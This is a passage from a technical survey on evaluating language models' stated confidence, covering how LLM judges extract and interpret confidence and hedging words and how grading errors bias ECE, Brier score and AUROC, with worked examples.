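Dropping unreadable responses becomes risky when they are more common in one of the conditions being compared. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether models could detect disturbances to their own internal computation. One model's responses were unreadable 6.7 percentage points more often under the real disturbance than under a sham one, and including the unreadable responses changed its detection estimate by 0.250. For another model, the difference was 2.7 points and the estimate changed by only 0.0004. Although this study measured detection, calibration estimates could change in the same way when a leaderboard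 compares a model that always states its confidence with one that often doesn't.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) handles unreadable scores by computing its results in three ways. The first uses every readable score. The second keeps only questions on which every method has at least five readable scores out of ten. The third records missing scores as 0 and leaves out AUROC, because so many responses would tie at that value. Agreement between the first two would suggest that a method's advantage doesn't come from missing scores on different questions than the other methods.

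### When the judge already knows the verdict

The HLE judge extracts the confidence after giving its verdict, so the verdict might affect which figure it picks when a response gives more than one. The GPT-4o judge in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* follows the same order.

If an answer mentioned two confidence figures and the judge took the higher one after a "yes" verdict and the lower one after a "no", the model would look better at recognising its own mistakes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 state 75% and 100 mention both 90% and 60%, and half of each group are right. A judge that ignores the verdict and picks each of the two figures half the time gives an AUROC of 0.5. A judge that always picks 90% for right answers and 60% for wrong ones raises it to 0.595. The ECE rises only from 25 to 26 points, so evaluators who looked only at calibration could miss the problem.

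Putting the confidence field before the verdict would test whether the verdict influences the confidence the judge extracts, but the judge would still see the reference answer. Extracting the confidence in a separate call, without the reference answer, would remove that influence too. If the verdict does influence the judge, grading first would raise the extracted confidence for right answers and lower it for wrong ones, whereas ordinary noise would affect both alike. Each version needs several runs, because MedVision found that a judge's output can vary even with sampling randomness turned off.

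A stricter test would keep the response fixed and change only the reference answer, so that the correct verdict switches from "yes" to "no". Because the stated confidence stays the same, any consistent difference in the extracted number must come from the reference answer or the verdict. Responses with several figures or a range would be the most informative.

It is unclear whether anyone has run any of these tests on stated confidence. Some evaluators avoid the problem without measuring it. MedVision's judge extracts answers without being given the reference answer. Tao and colleagues use a judge to rate hedging in the wording. They don't give it the reference answer, and they remove the stated number so that the number can't bias the rating.

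A judge that doesn't see the reference answer can still pick up clues about whether a response is correct. Tao and colleagues found that their judge tended to rate badly formatted responses as highly uncertain, and many of those responses were wrong. This raised the AUROC of small models even though they had not expressed their uncertainty any better. Obvious flaws in a response's argument could likewise influence a judge choosing between two stated numbers.

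Extracting confidence separately doesn't have to double the number of judge calls. A fixed pattern can extract the number from responses with one clear confidence line, so that only the rest go to a judge without access to the reference answer. Also running that judge on a sample of the clear responses would show how often it agrees with the pattern.

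## Turning words of doubt into a number

Many responses express doubt without giving a number. If a model replies "It was probably Wout Weghorst", the judge must assign a number itself, so the recorded confidence depends partly on how the judge interprets "probably". A judge that followed the HLE instructions literally would enter 100 despite the hedge, because the response contains no score.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that stated confidence depends on both whether a model can detect its own uncertainty and whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately. When the confidence is stated in words, the measurement also depends on how the judge interprets them.

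### One phrase read in two ways

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, calls every answer "likely" to be right, and gets 700 right. The table compares three judges that convert "likely" to different probabilities.

| Reading of "likely" | Apparent result | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Underconfident by 5 points | 0.05 | 0.2125 | 0.5 |
| 70% | Calibrated | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
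| 80% | Overconfident by 10 points | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.5 |

All of these readings fall within the usual range for people. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which compares models with people, combines several older surveys into one table of human readings. In one survey, the middle half of the readings of "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. In another, the mean reading was 72%.

For a phrase $w$, let $j(w)$ be the judge's reading, $h(w)$ the average human reading, and $a(w)$ the share of answers with that phrase that are right. Then

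$$j(w) - a(w) = \bigl[j(w) - h(w)\bigr] + \bigl[h(w) - a(w)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the difference between the judge's number and the number human readers would give, and the second is the miscalibration those readers would experience. If people read "likely" as 72%, the model in the example is overconfident by 2 points. A judge that reads it as 65% lowers the measured overconfidence by 7 points, and a judge that reads it as 80% raises it by 8.

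Using one judge for every model doesn't remove this error, because some models use certain phrases more often than others do. If the judge assigns too high a number to "probably" but the right number to "likely", a model that mostly uses "probably" will look more overconfident than an equally calibrated one that mostly uses "likely". AUROC is safer because two judges that rank the phrases in the same order will produce the same AUROC, unless one of them creates ties by giving two phrases the same number.

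### Decisiveness compared with repeated answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compare a response's wording with the model's consistency. Their judge, Gemini Ultra, extracts the claim in a response and rates its decisiveness from 0 to 1. They define decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give the claim, going only by the response. The answering model then answers the same question 20 more times, and the judge checks each new answer for a contradiction. The share of answers without one serves as the model's confidence. For a response with claims $A_1, \dots, A_n$,

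$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_i) - \mathrm{conf}(A_i)\bigr|.$$

If the judge rates "I think it was Weghorst" at 0.7 and 5 of the 20 new answers name someone else, the confidence is 0.75 and the faithfulness is 0.95. The calculation doesn't use the reference answer, so a model that names the same wrong player every time without hedging gets a perfect 1. Faithfulness therefore does not measure calibration.

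To compare models, Yona and colleagues average faithfulness as if each model's confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1. On this score, called cMFG, a model that never hedges gets 0.5. They tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With a plain prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Prompts that asked for hedging raised the best score to 0.70, but decisiveness was still only weakly correlated with confidence.

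The formula helps to explain how the score could rise without a stronger correlation. A model that hedged every answer at exactly 0.5 would score 0.75, because confidence values spread evenly from 0 to 1 are on average 0.25 away from 0.5. Indiscriminate hedging can therefore beat the best result in the study. The score of a model that never hedges would also rise, from 0.50 to 0.66, if the judge rated its answers at 0.8 instead of 1.

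Later studies have changed parts of the procedure. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages only over the range of confidence that a model actually uses. When a new answer neither supports nor contradicts the claim, *MetaFaith* (2025) counts it as half a contradiction.

Papers also differ on how they treat refusals. Yona and colleagues exclude them, which removes 1% of responses under the plain prompt and 10% under one of the hedging prompts. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses a judge prompt that assigns refusals a decisiveness of 1. Under the prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a firm statement that there is too little information scores towards 100 and an abstention scores towards 0, though "There isn't enough information to answer" seems to fit both rules.

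Several studies have compared the decisiveness ratings with human judgments. Yona and colleagues rewrote 100 answers to include hedges such as "highly likely", and the judge's average rating for each hedge generally agreed with a survey of how people read them. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, ratings from a newer judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, correlated at 0.884 with human ratings of short answers. Correlation is weak evidence for calibration, though, because a judge that rates every phrase 10 points too high can still have a correlation of 1. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also compares the judge's mean score for each hedge word with the human median, which would reveal a constant shift.

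The judge and the model it rates can also share a scale. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis of how people interpret hedges to match hedges to levels of confidence, and aligns the judge's scale with the same meta-analysis. A good score then indicates that the model picked the right phrase on that scale, but readers who interpret the hedges differently might still misjudge its confidence.

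### A simulated reader

A long text may offer several answers, each with its own degree of doubt. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts from it. They measure this by using Anthropic's Claude 2.0 as a simulated reader.

The evaluation starts from a quiz question with a known answer. Claude turns the question into an open request, such as a request for a paragraph on the term for elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals. The answering model writes the paragraph. The simulated reader then receives the original question and the paragraph, lists every answer in the paragraph, and gives each one a probability. It is instructed to ignore any prior knowledge of the subject. Claude grades the most probable answer, and that answer's probability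 is used as the confidence when calculating the expected calibration error (ECE).

In a published example, the paragraph gives "metalloids" a 70% likelihood, "semimetals" 20% and "semiconductors" 10%. The reference answer is "metalloids", so a reader who copies the numbers records a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 1. If a paragraph offers no answer, the evaluators record an accuracy of 0 and a confidence of 100%, the same penalty as in HLE.

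Band and colleagues also used the reader's forecasts to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model. The reward was mainly the logarithm of the probability that a small substitute for the reader gave to the correct answer. On average, this reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probabilities, so exaggerating confidence or hedging everything lowers it. The trained model had a much lower ECE than versions trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy.

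Part of that improvement comes from expressing any doubt at all. The evaluators fixed the confidence of the factual versions at 100%, which makes their ECE equal to their error rate. But the trained model's confidences also covered a wide range, and accuracy rose with confidence, so the model did more than lower every confidence by the same amount.

Human readers confirmed the ranking of the models, but their readings of individual texts differed from Claude's. Over 1,008 examples, the correlation between human and Claude confidences was 0.626 for the trained model. The correlation between two people was 0.886, measured on about 5% of the examples. The evaluators removed the labels of five annotators who agreed poorly with Claude, so 0.626 may overstate the agreement.

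Most of the quiz answers came with numerical confidences, but the biographies the model wrote in another test contained more words of doubt. To help Claude turn these words into numbers, the evaluators gave it a short table from an earlier study of how people interpret such words. The table lists "likely" at 75%, "possible" at 30% and "doubtful" at 10%. The published biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne uses "I believe", "I am certain" and "I am uncertain whether". None of these phrases is in the table, so Claude had to infer their values from the ones listed.

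### A phrase as a range of probabilities

A single number for "likely" doesn't show that one person may mean a range of probabilities by it, or that people disagree about its meaning. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, therefore represent each phrase by a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. They fit the curves to two surveys, one of 142 radiologists and one of 123 people, mostly undergraduates.

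To calculate the ECE, they split each answer across the bins. If 30% of the curve for "likely" lies between 60% and 70%, 30% of each "likely" answer counts towards that bin. In each bin, they compare the weighted share of right answers with the weighted mean confidence. They then average the gaps across bins as usual.

Suppose a model uses only the word "likely" and is right 70% of the time, while half of its readers take the word as 60% and half as 80%. The mean reading is 70%, so the ordinary ECE is 0. If the ECE is computed over the distribution of readings instead, each half is 10 points off, and the ECE is 0.10. The model can't lower this without changing its wording, because the error comes from disagreement among readers. An ECE computed this way therefore shouldn't be compared with one based on single numbers.

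Wang and colleagues tested three sources for the distributions. The first was the survey of 123 people. The second was the answering model, which wrote a new distribution for each answer. The third was a fixed list of 12 phrases, for which GPT-4o had generated the distributions. The table gives the ECE first on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and then on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

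| Answering model | Human survey | New distribution per answer | GPT-4o's fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.20 / 0.37 | 0.16 / 0.30 | 0.11 / 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.19 / 0.43 | 0.13 / 0.36 | 0.09 / 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 / 0.44 | 0.23 / 0.43 | 0.13 / 0.30 |

On SciQ, GPT-4o's list roughly halved the ECE compared with the survey, while accuracy hardly changed. The survey and GPT-4o's list also give the model different phrases to choose from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mapping. The survey is closer to how people read these phrases, so a low ECE under GPT-4o's list doesn't mean that people would be less misled.

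The same caution applies when a model seems better calibrated in words than in numbers. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.18 on SciQ and 0.52 on TruthfulQA when asked for a numerical probability. When it chose a phrase from its own list, and the evaluators converted the phrase to its mean, the figures were 0.07 and 0.22. Perhaps GPT-4o expresses doubt more accurately in words. But the list may also assign lower numbers than GPT-4o would have stated, which would reduce its overconfidence even if its estimates of its own reliability were no better.

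### How people and models read the same phrases

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten models the same task. Each item described a named speaker's uncertain belief, for example that it was unlikely to rain that day. The task was to estimate how probable the speaker thought the statement was. The study used 14 phrases expressing uncertainty, and the first set of 60 statements was about things nobody could check, such as whether a stranger's boss had two pets.

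The researchers scored each response by the share of people who had chosen the same value on a scale with 5-point steps. The best possible score was 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, GPT-4 24.4% and Gemini 25.4%. Seven of the ten models scored higher than the average person, largely because they stayed close to the most common human reading. Gemini's mean reading of a phrase differed from the human mean by 4.1 points on average, and GPT-4's by 4.6. The two weakest models were off by more than 20 points, compared with about 25 for random responses.

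The best models were therefore good substitutes for a typical reader, but an error of 4 or 5 points is about as large as the gap that made the "likely" model look underconfident.

Newer models have similar strengths. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, eleven phrases with no speaker or statement attached, and compared the responses with a benchmark that combines 20 human studies. On average, the models ranked the phrases as people do but gave most of them higher probabilities. People's values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. A judge with this upward shift would rate hedged answers as more confident than people would.

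The models and people disagreed most about "possible", which the models rated at about 51 on average and people at 37. Human sources also differ. The table that Band and colleagues used gives 30%, while *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models should express doubt, cites studies with an average of 42% and a range from 17% to 89%. It also notes that people read the same phrase as more probable when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one, so no fixed value suits every question.

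Petridis and colleagues found that asking for an explanation made each model's readings more consistent from run to run but increased the differences between models. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a number one model repeats after explaining itself would match another model's reading.

### When the judge has its own belief about the answer

A judge should read "likely" the same way whether the claim is true or false. Belem and colleagues tested whether models do this, using 60 general-knowledge statements, half true and half false. Six of the better models rated the same phrases an average of 7.0 points lower when the statement was false. People showed a much smaller difference. For "possible", the reported gap was 49.5 points. On another 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a significant gap, ranging from about 6 to 17 points.

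The instructions asked for the speaker's belief, so the models were mixing in their own. The same error in a judge would inflate AUROC, just as letting the verdict decide between two stated figures would. If a model calls every answer "likely", a judge that read the word as 77% for every right answer and 70% for every wrong one would raise the model's AUROC from 0.5 to 1. A real judge would be less consistent, but the error would still raise AUROC. Showing the judge the reference answer could strengthen the effect, since that answer shows which claims are wrong. Hedging may also affect the verdict, if a judge grades hedged answers more harshly.

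*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* both try to prevent this bias by telling the judge in the prompt to score the tone without using outside knowledge. A similar request did not prevent the bias in Belem and colleagues' study, so the instruction needs testing. Petridis and colleagues used newer models but presented the phrases alone, so their results can't show whether current judges still have this bias.

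Evaluators can limit the problem by having the judge copy the phrase and letting software look up its value. Wang and colleagues did this with radiology reports. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to extract each finding and its phrase, such as "pneumonia" and "likely", and took the probabilities from the survey of radiologists. On about 150 hand-labelled examples, average accuracy across categories was 93% for X-ray reports and 88% for CT reports.

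A table ignores context and may have no entry for "I'm not sure, but". But once evaluators have saved the phrases, they can recalculate the result with different tables and report the range. In the older survey, the middle half of human readings of "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. Changing the table's value for "likely" from 55% to 85% moves the model that is right 70% of the time from 15 points underconfident to 15 points overconfident.

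## How random grading errors change calibration figures

A judge can mark a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Its sensitivity, $s$, is the share of right answers that it marks right, and its specificity, $t$, is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. Here, grading errors are random if both rates are the same at every level of stated confidence. Asking more questions doesn't make random errors cancel out. When most of the answers in a group are right, the judge has many chances to reject a right answer and few to accept a wrong one, so the group looks less accurate than it is.

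### How often judges err on short answers

Evaluators often report only how often a judge agrees with human raters, which doesn't show how its errors divide between false rejections and false acceptances. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, gives this breakdown for GPT-4o's answers. The judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge rejected 10.8% that people accepted, and accepted only 0.9% that people rejected. People accepted 72.0% of the answers, so the judge's sensitivity was 61.2/72.0, or 85%, and its specificity was 27.1/28.0, or 97%.

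Agreement is higher on simpler material. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a human annotator agreed with the judge on 98.0% of factual questions with one answer and 99.3% of those with several. *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, reports 92.8% agreement over 3,313 list items. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared a GPT-5 judge with a program that matched whole-number answers exactly, and the two agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. The judge accepted answers the program rejected in 0.50% of all responses and rejected answers the program accepted in 0.19%. The judge's specificity depends on how many responses were wrong. It would be 99% if half were wrong and 95% if only a tenth were.

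A judge can also follow the reference answer and still be wrong about the facts. For *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had annotators look up the facts without seeing the reference answers. A judge that was given only the reference answers accepted 2.7% of the answers these annotators found wrong and rejected 19.8% of those they found right. In an earlier set of 624 answers, reference-based judging had accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones, mostly because the lists of reference answers were incomplete.

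A worked example can reasonably assume that the grader has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. Both values are too low for simple factual questions, and the sensitivity is too high where reference answers are incomplete.

### A calibrated model that looks miscalibrated

Suppose a share $a$ of the answers in a confidence group are right. The judge accepts a share $s$ of these and, by mistake, a share $1-t$ of the wrong ones. The share it marks right is

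$$\hat a = s\,a + (1-t)(1-a).$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula for a model's overall accuracy. If the judge's error rates don't depend on the confidence, it holds within each confidence group too. The measured gap between the stated confidence $c$ and the share marked right is then

$$c - \hat a = (c - a) + \bigl[(1-s)\,a - (1-t)(1-a)\bigr].$$

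The first term is the true gap and the bracket is the judge's contribution. For a perfectly calibrated model, $a = c$, so the true gap is zero and the measured gap is

$$(1-s)\,c - (1-t)(1-c).$$

The table shows this false gap for a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity and for a strict judge with rates close to those Feng and colleagues measured. A positive gap looks like overconfidence.

| Stated confidence and true share right | Share marked right, $s = t = 0.95$ | False gap, $s = t = 0.95$ | False gap, $s = 0.80$, $t = 0.97$ |
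|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | +4.5 points | +18.9 points |
| 75% | 72.5% | +2.5 points | +14.3 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | +8.5 points |
| 25% | 27.5% | −2.5 points | +2.8 points |
| 5% | 9.5% | −4.5 points | −1.9 points |

With equal error rates, the false gap disappears at 50%, where the judge's wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances balance. In general they balance when the true share right is

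$$a^* = \frac{1-t}{(1-s)+(1-t)}.$$

Groups with accuracy above the balance point $a^*$ look less accurate than they are, and groups below it look more accurate. In an example by Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so $a^*$ is 75%. For the strict judge in the table, $a^*$ is only 13%, so a calibrated model would look overconfident at almost every confidence level.

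Roughly 3% of the reference answers in SimpleQA are wrong. These errors would have a similar effect, making a calibrated group at 95% confidence look overconfident by nearly 3 points.

### When the false gap matters

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on hard questions and gets 10% right. With $s = 0.95$ and $t = 0.98$, the judge marks 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.3% right, so the measured gap is 78.7 points instead of 80. The judge's errors make the model look slightly better calibrated because the model gives nine times as many wrong answers as right ones, and the judge therefore accepts more wrong answers than it rejects right ones.

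Apart from sampling noise, random grading errors at these rates can change each group's gap, and therefore the ECE and the RMS calibration error, by at most 5 points. Random errors of this size could not produce the 31-point difference between the calibration errors of the second and third models on the HLE leaderboard.

Random grading errors can reverse a comparison between two well-calibrated models. Suppose both models give the same answers, 92% of them right, but one always states 95% confidence and the other always states 85%. The first is overconfident by 3 points and the second is underconfident by 7. A judge that grades 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers correctly ($s = t = 0.95$) marks 87.8% of the answers right. The measured gaps are then 7.2 points for the first model and 2.8 for the second, so the less calibrated model looks better.

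The formula for $\hat a$ also implies that the judge shrinks every measured difference in accuracy between groups by the factor $s + t - 1$, known as Youden's J. This factor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. With $s = t = 0.95$ it is 0.90, so groups that are truly 90% and 10% right appear to be 86% and 14% right.

Some judges do much worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports J for two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For the judge Gemma 4 31B, J was 0.64 and 0.67 on the maths answers of two small models. On biology, it was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. The judges presumably graded without the answer key, since checking a multiple-choice answer against a key is easy. At a J of 0.18, the groups that are 90% and 10% right would appear only about 14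 points apart, and the calibration curve would be almost flat. The difference between the two biology figures also matters when comparing models, because a judge with different error rates for two equally calibrated models would give them different false gaps.

### The Brier score

Suppose the judge flips any verdict with the same probability $e$, so that $s = t = 1 - e$. An answer stated with confidence $c$ has a penalty of $(1-c)^2$ if the judge marks it right and $c^2$ if the judge marks it wrong. A flipped verdict swaps one for the other. Whatever the true outcome $z$, the two penalties add up to $c^2 + (1-c)^2$, so the expected penalty is

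$$(1-e)(c-z)^2 + e\bigl[c^2 + (1-c)^2 - (c-z)^2\bigr].$$

Collecting terms and averaging over all answers gives the expected Brier score in terms of the true score $B$:

$$\mathrm{E}[\hat B] = (1-2e)\,B + e \cdot \mathrm{mean}\bigl(c^2 + (1-c)^2\bigr).$$

For the ten toy answers used to introduce the scores, $B$ is 0.272 and the mean of $c^2 + (1-c)^2$ is 0.704. With $e = 0.05$, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.272 + 0.05 × 0.704 = 0.280.

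The second term is largest for confidences near 0 or 100%, so random errors worsen a model's score more if it states extreme confidences. These errors reverse the ranking of the two models that are right 92% of the time. The true Brier scores are 0.0745 for the model that always states 95% and 0.0785 for the one that always states 85%. With 5% of verdicts flipped, the expected scores rise to 0.1123 and 0.1079.

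Feng and colleagues derive an identity that explains such reversals for any kind of grading error. Take two sets of confidences, $c_i$ and $d_i$, for the same answers. If the judge gives the verdicts $\hat z_i$ instead of the true outcomes $z_i$, the difference between the two Brier scores changes by

$$-2 \cdot \mathrm{mean}\bigl[(c_i - d_i)(\hat z_i - z_i)\bigr].$$

An error therefore matters only where the two confidences differ, and rejecting a right answer always favours the lower one. In the example, the confidences differ by 0.10 and the judge lowers the accuracy by 0.042, so the difference between their scores changes by 0.0084. This turns the higher confidence's lead of 0.0040 into a deficit of 0.0044.

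Their experiment used exact string matching, a much stricter grader than most judges, to choose between the models' stated confidence and alternatives such as recalibrated versions of it. On 141 new answers, exact matching rejected 42% of the right ones and accepted none of the wrong ones. The chosen alternatives had a Brier score 0.239 lower than the stated confidence under exact matching, but 0.103 higher under human grades. On a second set of questions, the difference under human grades was only 0.017, and its margin of error included zero. All the LLM judges they tested agreed with people about the better choice on the pooled 141 answers, so the reversal is evidence only about very strict grading.

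### AUROC

AUROC compares pairs of right and wrong answers, but evaluators must rely on the judge's verdicts to form those pairs. The effect of grading errors therefore depends on the share of "right" verdicts that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), and the share of "wrong" verdicts that are correct, called the negative predictive value (NPV).

Draw one answer that the judge marked right and one that it marked wrong. With probability PPV × NPV both verdicts are true, and the first answer has the higher confidence as often as the true AUROC implies. With probability (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV) both are false, so the pair is the wrong way round. Otherwise the two answers are both right or both wrong, and either is equally likely to have the higher confidence. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, add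 up these cases, and their result simplifies to

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUROC}} - 0.5 = (\mathrm{PPV} + \mathrm{NPV} - 1)(\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5).$$

The judge in *Beyond Case Law* has a PPV of 98.6% and an NPV of 71.5%, so more than a quarter of its rejections were mistaken. The factor, PPV + NPV − 1, is 0.70, which would make a true AUROC of 0.80 appear as 0.71.

PPV and NPV depend on the answering model's accuracy as well as on the judge. The next table varies only that accuracy, with $s = t = 0.95$ and a true AUROC of 0.80 throughout.

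| True accuracy | PPV | NPV | Factor | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 99.7% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 99.4% | 67.9% | 0.67 | 0.70 |

If a model answers 5% of questions correctly and the judge accepts one wrong answer in twenty, about half of the answers the judge marks right are wrong. Grading errors therefore affect AUROC especially strongly on very hard benchmarks, where they barely change a large calibration error.

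Santilli and colleagues conclude that random errors should preserve the ranking of different confidence measures, as long as the judge is better than chance. This holds when the measures apply to the same answers, because they then share one PPV and one NPV, but not when a leaderboard compares answering models with different accuracies. For example, two models with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.77 and 0.70 if the first were right half the time and the second 90% of the time. Santilli and colleagues also describe AUROC as unbiased under random errors, but by their own derivation the errors move it closer to 0.5.

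When right and wrong answers are equally common and the judge flips verdicts at rate $e$, PPV and NPV both equal $1 - e$ and the factor is $1 - 2e$. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues derive this case directly in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025). They also found that measured AUROC varies with the choice of judge, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, and that averaging the AUROC over four judges roughly halves this spread. The average is still too close to 0.5 because each judge's errors pull its own AUROC in that direction.

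Random grading errors reduce some measures of discrimination less than they reduce AUROC. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) flipped correctness labels at random and computed a different discrimination score. With 30% of the labels flipped, one model's score fell by 12%, from 20.90 to 18.42. With balanced classes, the same flips would remove 60% of an AUROC's distance from 0.5.

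### Adding random extraction errors

A judge that also misreads confidences puts some answers in the wrong group. As a simple model, suppose that for a share $r$ of answers it records the confidence of another answer picked at random. A recorded 95% then usually comes from an answer stated at 95%, but sometimes from an answer that could have any confidence. If the model's overall accuracy is $\bar a$, the share truly right among answers recorded at a given confidence is

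$$(1-r)\,a + r\,\bar a.$$

Misreading therefore pulls every group towards the model's overall accuracy, while misgrading pulls it towards the judge's balance point $a^*$. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share marked right is

$$\hat a = (1-t) + (s+t-1)\bigl[(1-r)\,a + r\,\bar a\bigr].$$

Suppose a calibrated model states 95% confidence on half its answers and 55% on the other half, so it is right 75% of the time overall. The table compares the effects of misreading 5% of the confidences, flipping 5% of the grades, and doing both.

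| Errors | Marked right at 95% | Marked right at 55% | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 55% | 0 | 0.148 | 0.767 |
| Extraction only | 94% | 56% | 0.010 | 0.152 | 0.753 |
| Grading only | 90.5% | 54.5% | 0.025 | 0.168 | 0.726 |
| Both | 89.6% | 55.4% | 0.029 | 0.172 | 0.714 |

At 95% confidence, misreading and grading errors both lower the apparent accuracy. At 55% they act in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the combined ECE of 0.029 is smaller than the sum of the ECEs that each error produces alone. Random misreading multiplies AUROC's distance from 0.5 by $1 - r$, here 0.95, and grading errors multiply it by 0.846, for a combined factor of 0.804.

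When a judge converts words of doubt into numbers, it may misread the intended value by a few percentage points in either direction. If these misreadings average to zero and are unrelated to the outcome or the verdict, they add their variance to the Brier score, regardless of any grading errors. A standard deviation of 10 points adds 0.01, slightly more than the increase in the toy set's score when 5% of the grades were flipped.

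Errors in recording confidence can hide grading errors if they mostly go in one direction. Suppose a calibrated model always states 80%, and the judge has $s = t = 0.95$. The judge marks 77% of the answers right, which looks like 3 points of overconfidence. If it also records 8% instead of 80% for one answer in 25, the mean recorded confidence falls by 2.9 points, and the average gap almost vanishes. Sorting the answers into bins by recorded confidence would expose the problem, because the judge would have marked 77% of the answers in the 8% bin right.

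## Grading errors that depend on the confidence or its wording

Random grading errors pull the AUROC of every confidence measure towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the best measure usually stays the best. But a judge that makes more mistakes on hedged answers than on firm ones can raise one measure's score while lowering another's. Stated confidence is especially vulnerable to such errors because the judge often reads the confidence, or the hedges that express it, in the response it grades.

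### A judge that rejects hedged answers

Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers. It states 500 firmly, at 90% confidence, and hedges the other 500, at 60% confidence, so 450 of the firm answers and 300 of the hedged ones are right. The judge wrongly rejects 30 of the 300 right hedged answers and grades everything else correctly. The table compares this judge with one that also rejects 30 right answers but picks them at random, 12 from the hedged answers and 18 from the firm ones.

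| Judge's errors | ECE | RMS error | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.700 |
| Rejects 30 hedged right answers | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.171 | 0.723 |
| Rejects 30 right answers at random | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.679 |

The two judges produce the same ECE, but one raises the AUROC and the other lowers it. The difference comes from the 30 right answers among the 280 that the judge marked wrong. AUROC compares the confidence of each with that of the right answers the judge accepted. Both answers in such a pair are right, so neither should tend to have the higher confidence, and when the rejections are random, each has it half the time. But when all 30 rejected answers are hedged, the accepted answer has the higher confidence in 81% of the comparisons, counting ties as half, which raises the AUROC because the model doubted answers that were right.

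This credit can reverse a ranking. For example, a second confidence measure, such as how often the model repeats an answer when asked again, might have a true AUROC of 0.74 and be unrelated to hedging among right answers and among wrong ones. Both judges would lower its AUROC to 0.714. It would still rank above stated confidence, which scores 0.679, under the judge that rejects answers at random. Under the judge that penalizes hedges, it would rank below stated confidence, as would any such measure with a true AUROC below 0.75.

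The judge also makes hedging look like a bad policy. The model appears overconfident by 6 points on its hedged answers and perfectly calibrated on its firm ones, which suggests that it should hedge more strongly. Its measured accuracy is 72%, while a model that gave the same answers without hedges would be measured at the correct 75%.

How often real judges behave like this depends on the judge and its instructions. Santilli and colleagues hypothesize that vocabulary and writing style could distort the results when a judge grades responses with stated confidence, but they did not test this. Some instructions are meant to prevent the problem. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) told the judge to accept a right answer despite minor hedging and to reject a wrong one even if the model had hedged it. The HLE prompt instead requires a "no" for any ambiguity, so a strict judge might reject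 "probably Weghorst, though it could have been someone else".

Telling the judge to ignore hedges isn't enough to rule out a penalty for hedging, since models asked to report only a speaker's belief still mixed in their own. A more direct test is to have the judge grade each response twice, once as written and once with the hedges removed. If the judge accepts more correct answers without the hedges, the difference is the penalty for hedging.

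### How answer length favoured some measures

Hedging is one example of a more general problem that Santilli and colleagues call mutual bias. A confidence measure and a grader usually work separately, so their errors can be connected only through something in the question or the answer that affects both. If the grader tends to accept high-confidence wrong answers or reject low-confidence correct ones, the measured AUROC is too high. If it does the opposite, the AUROC is too low.

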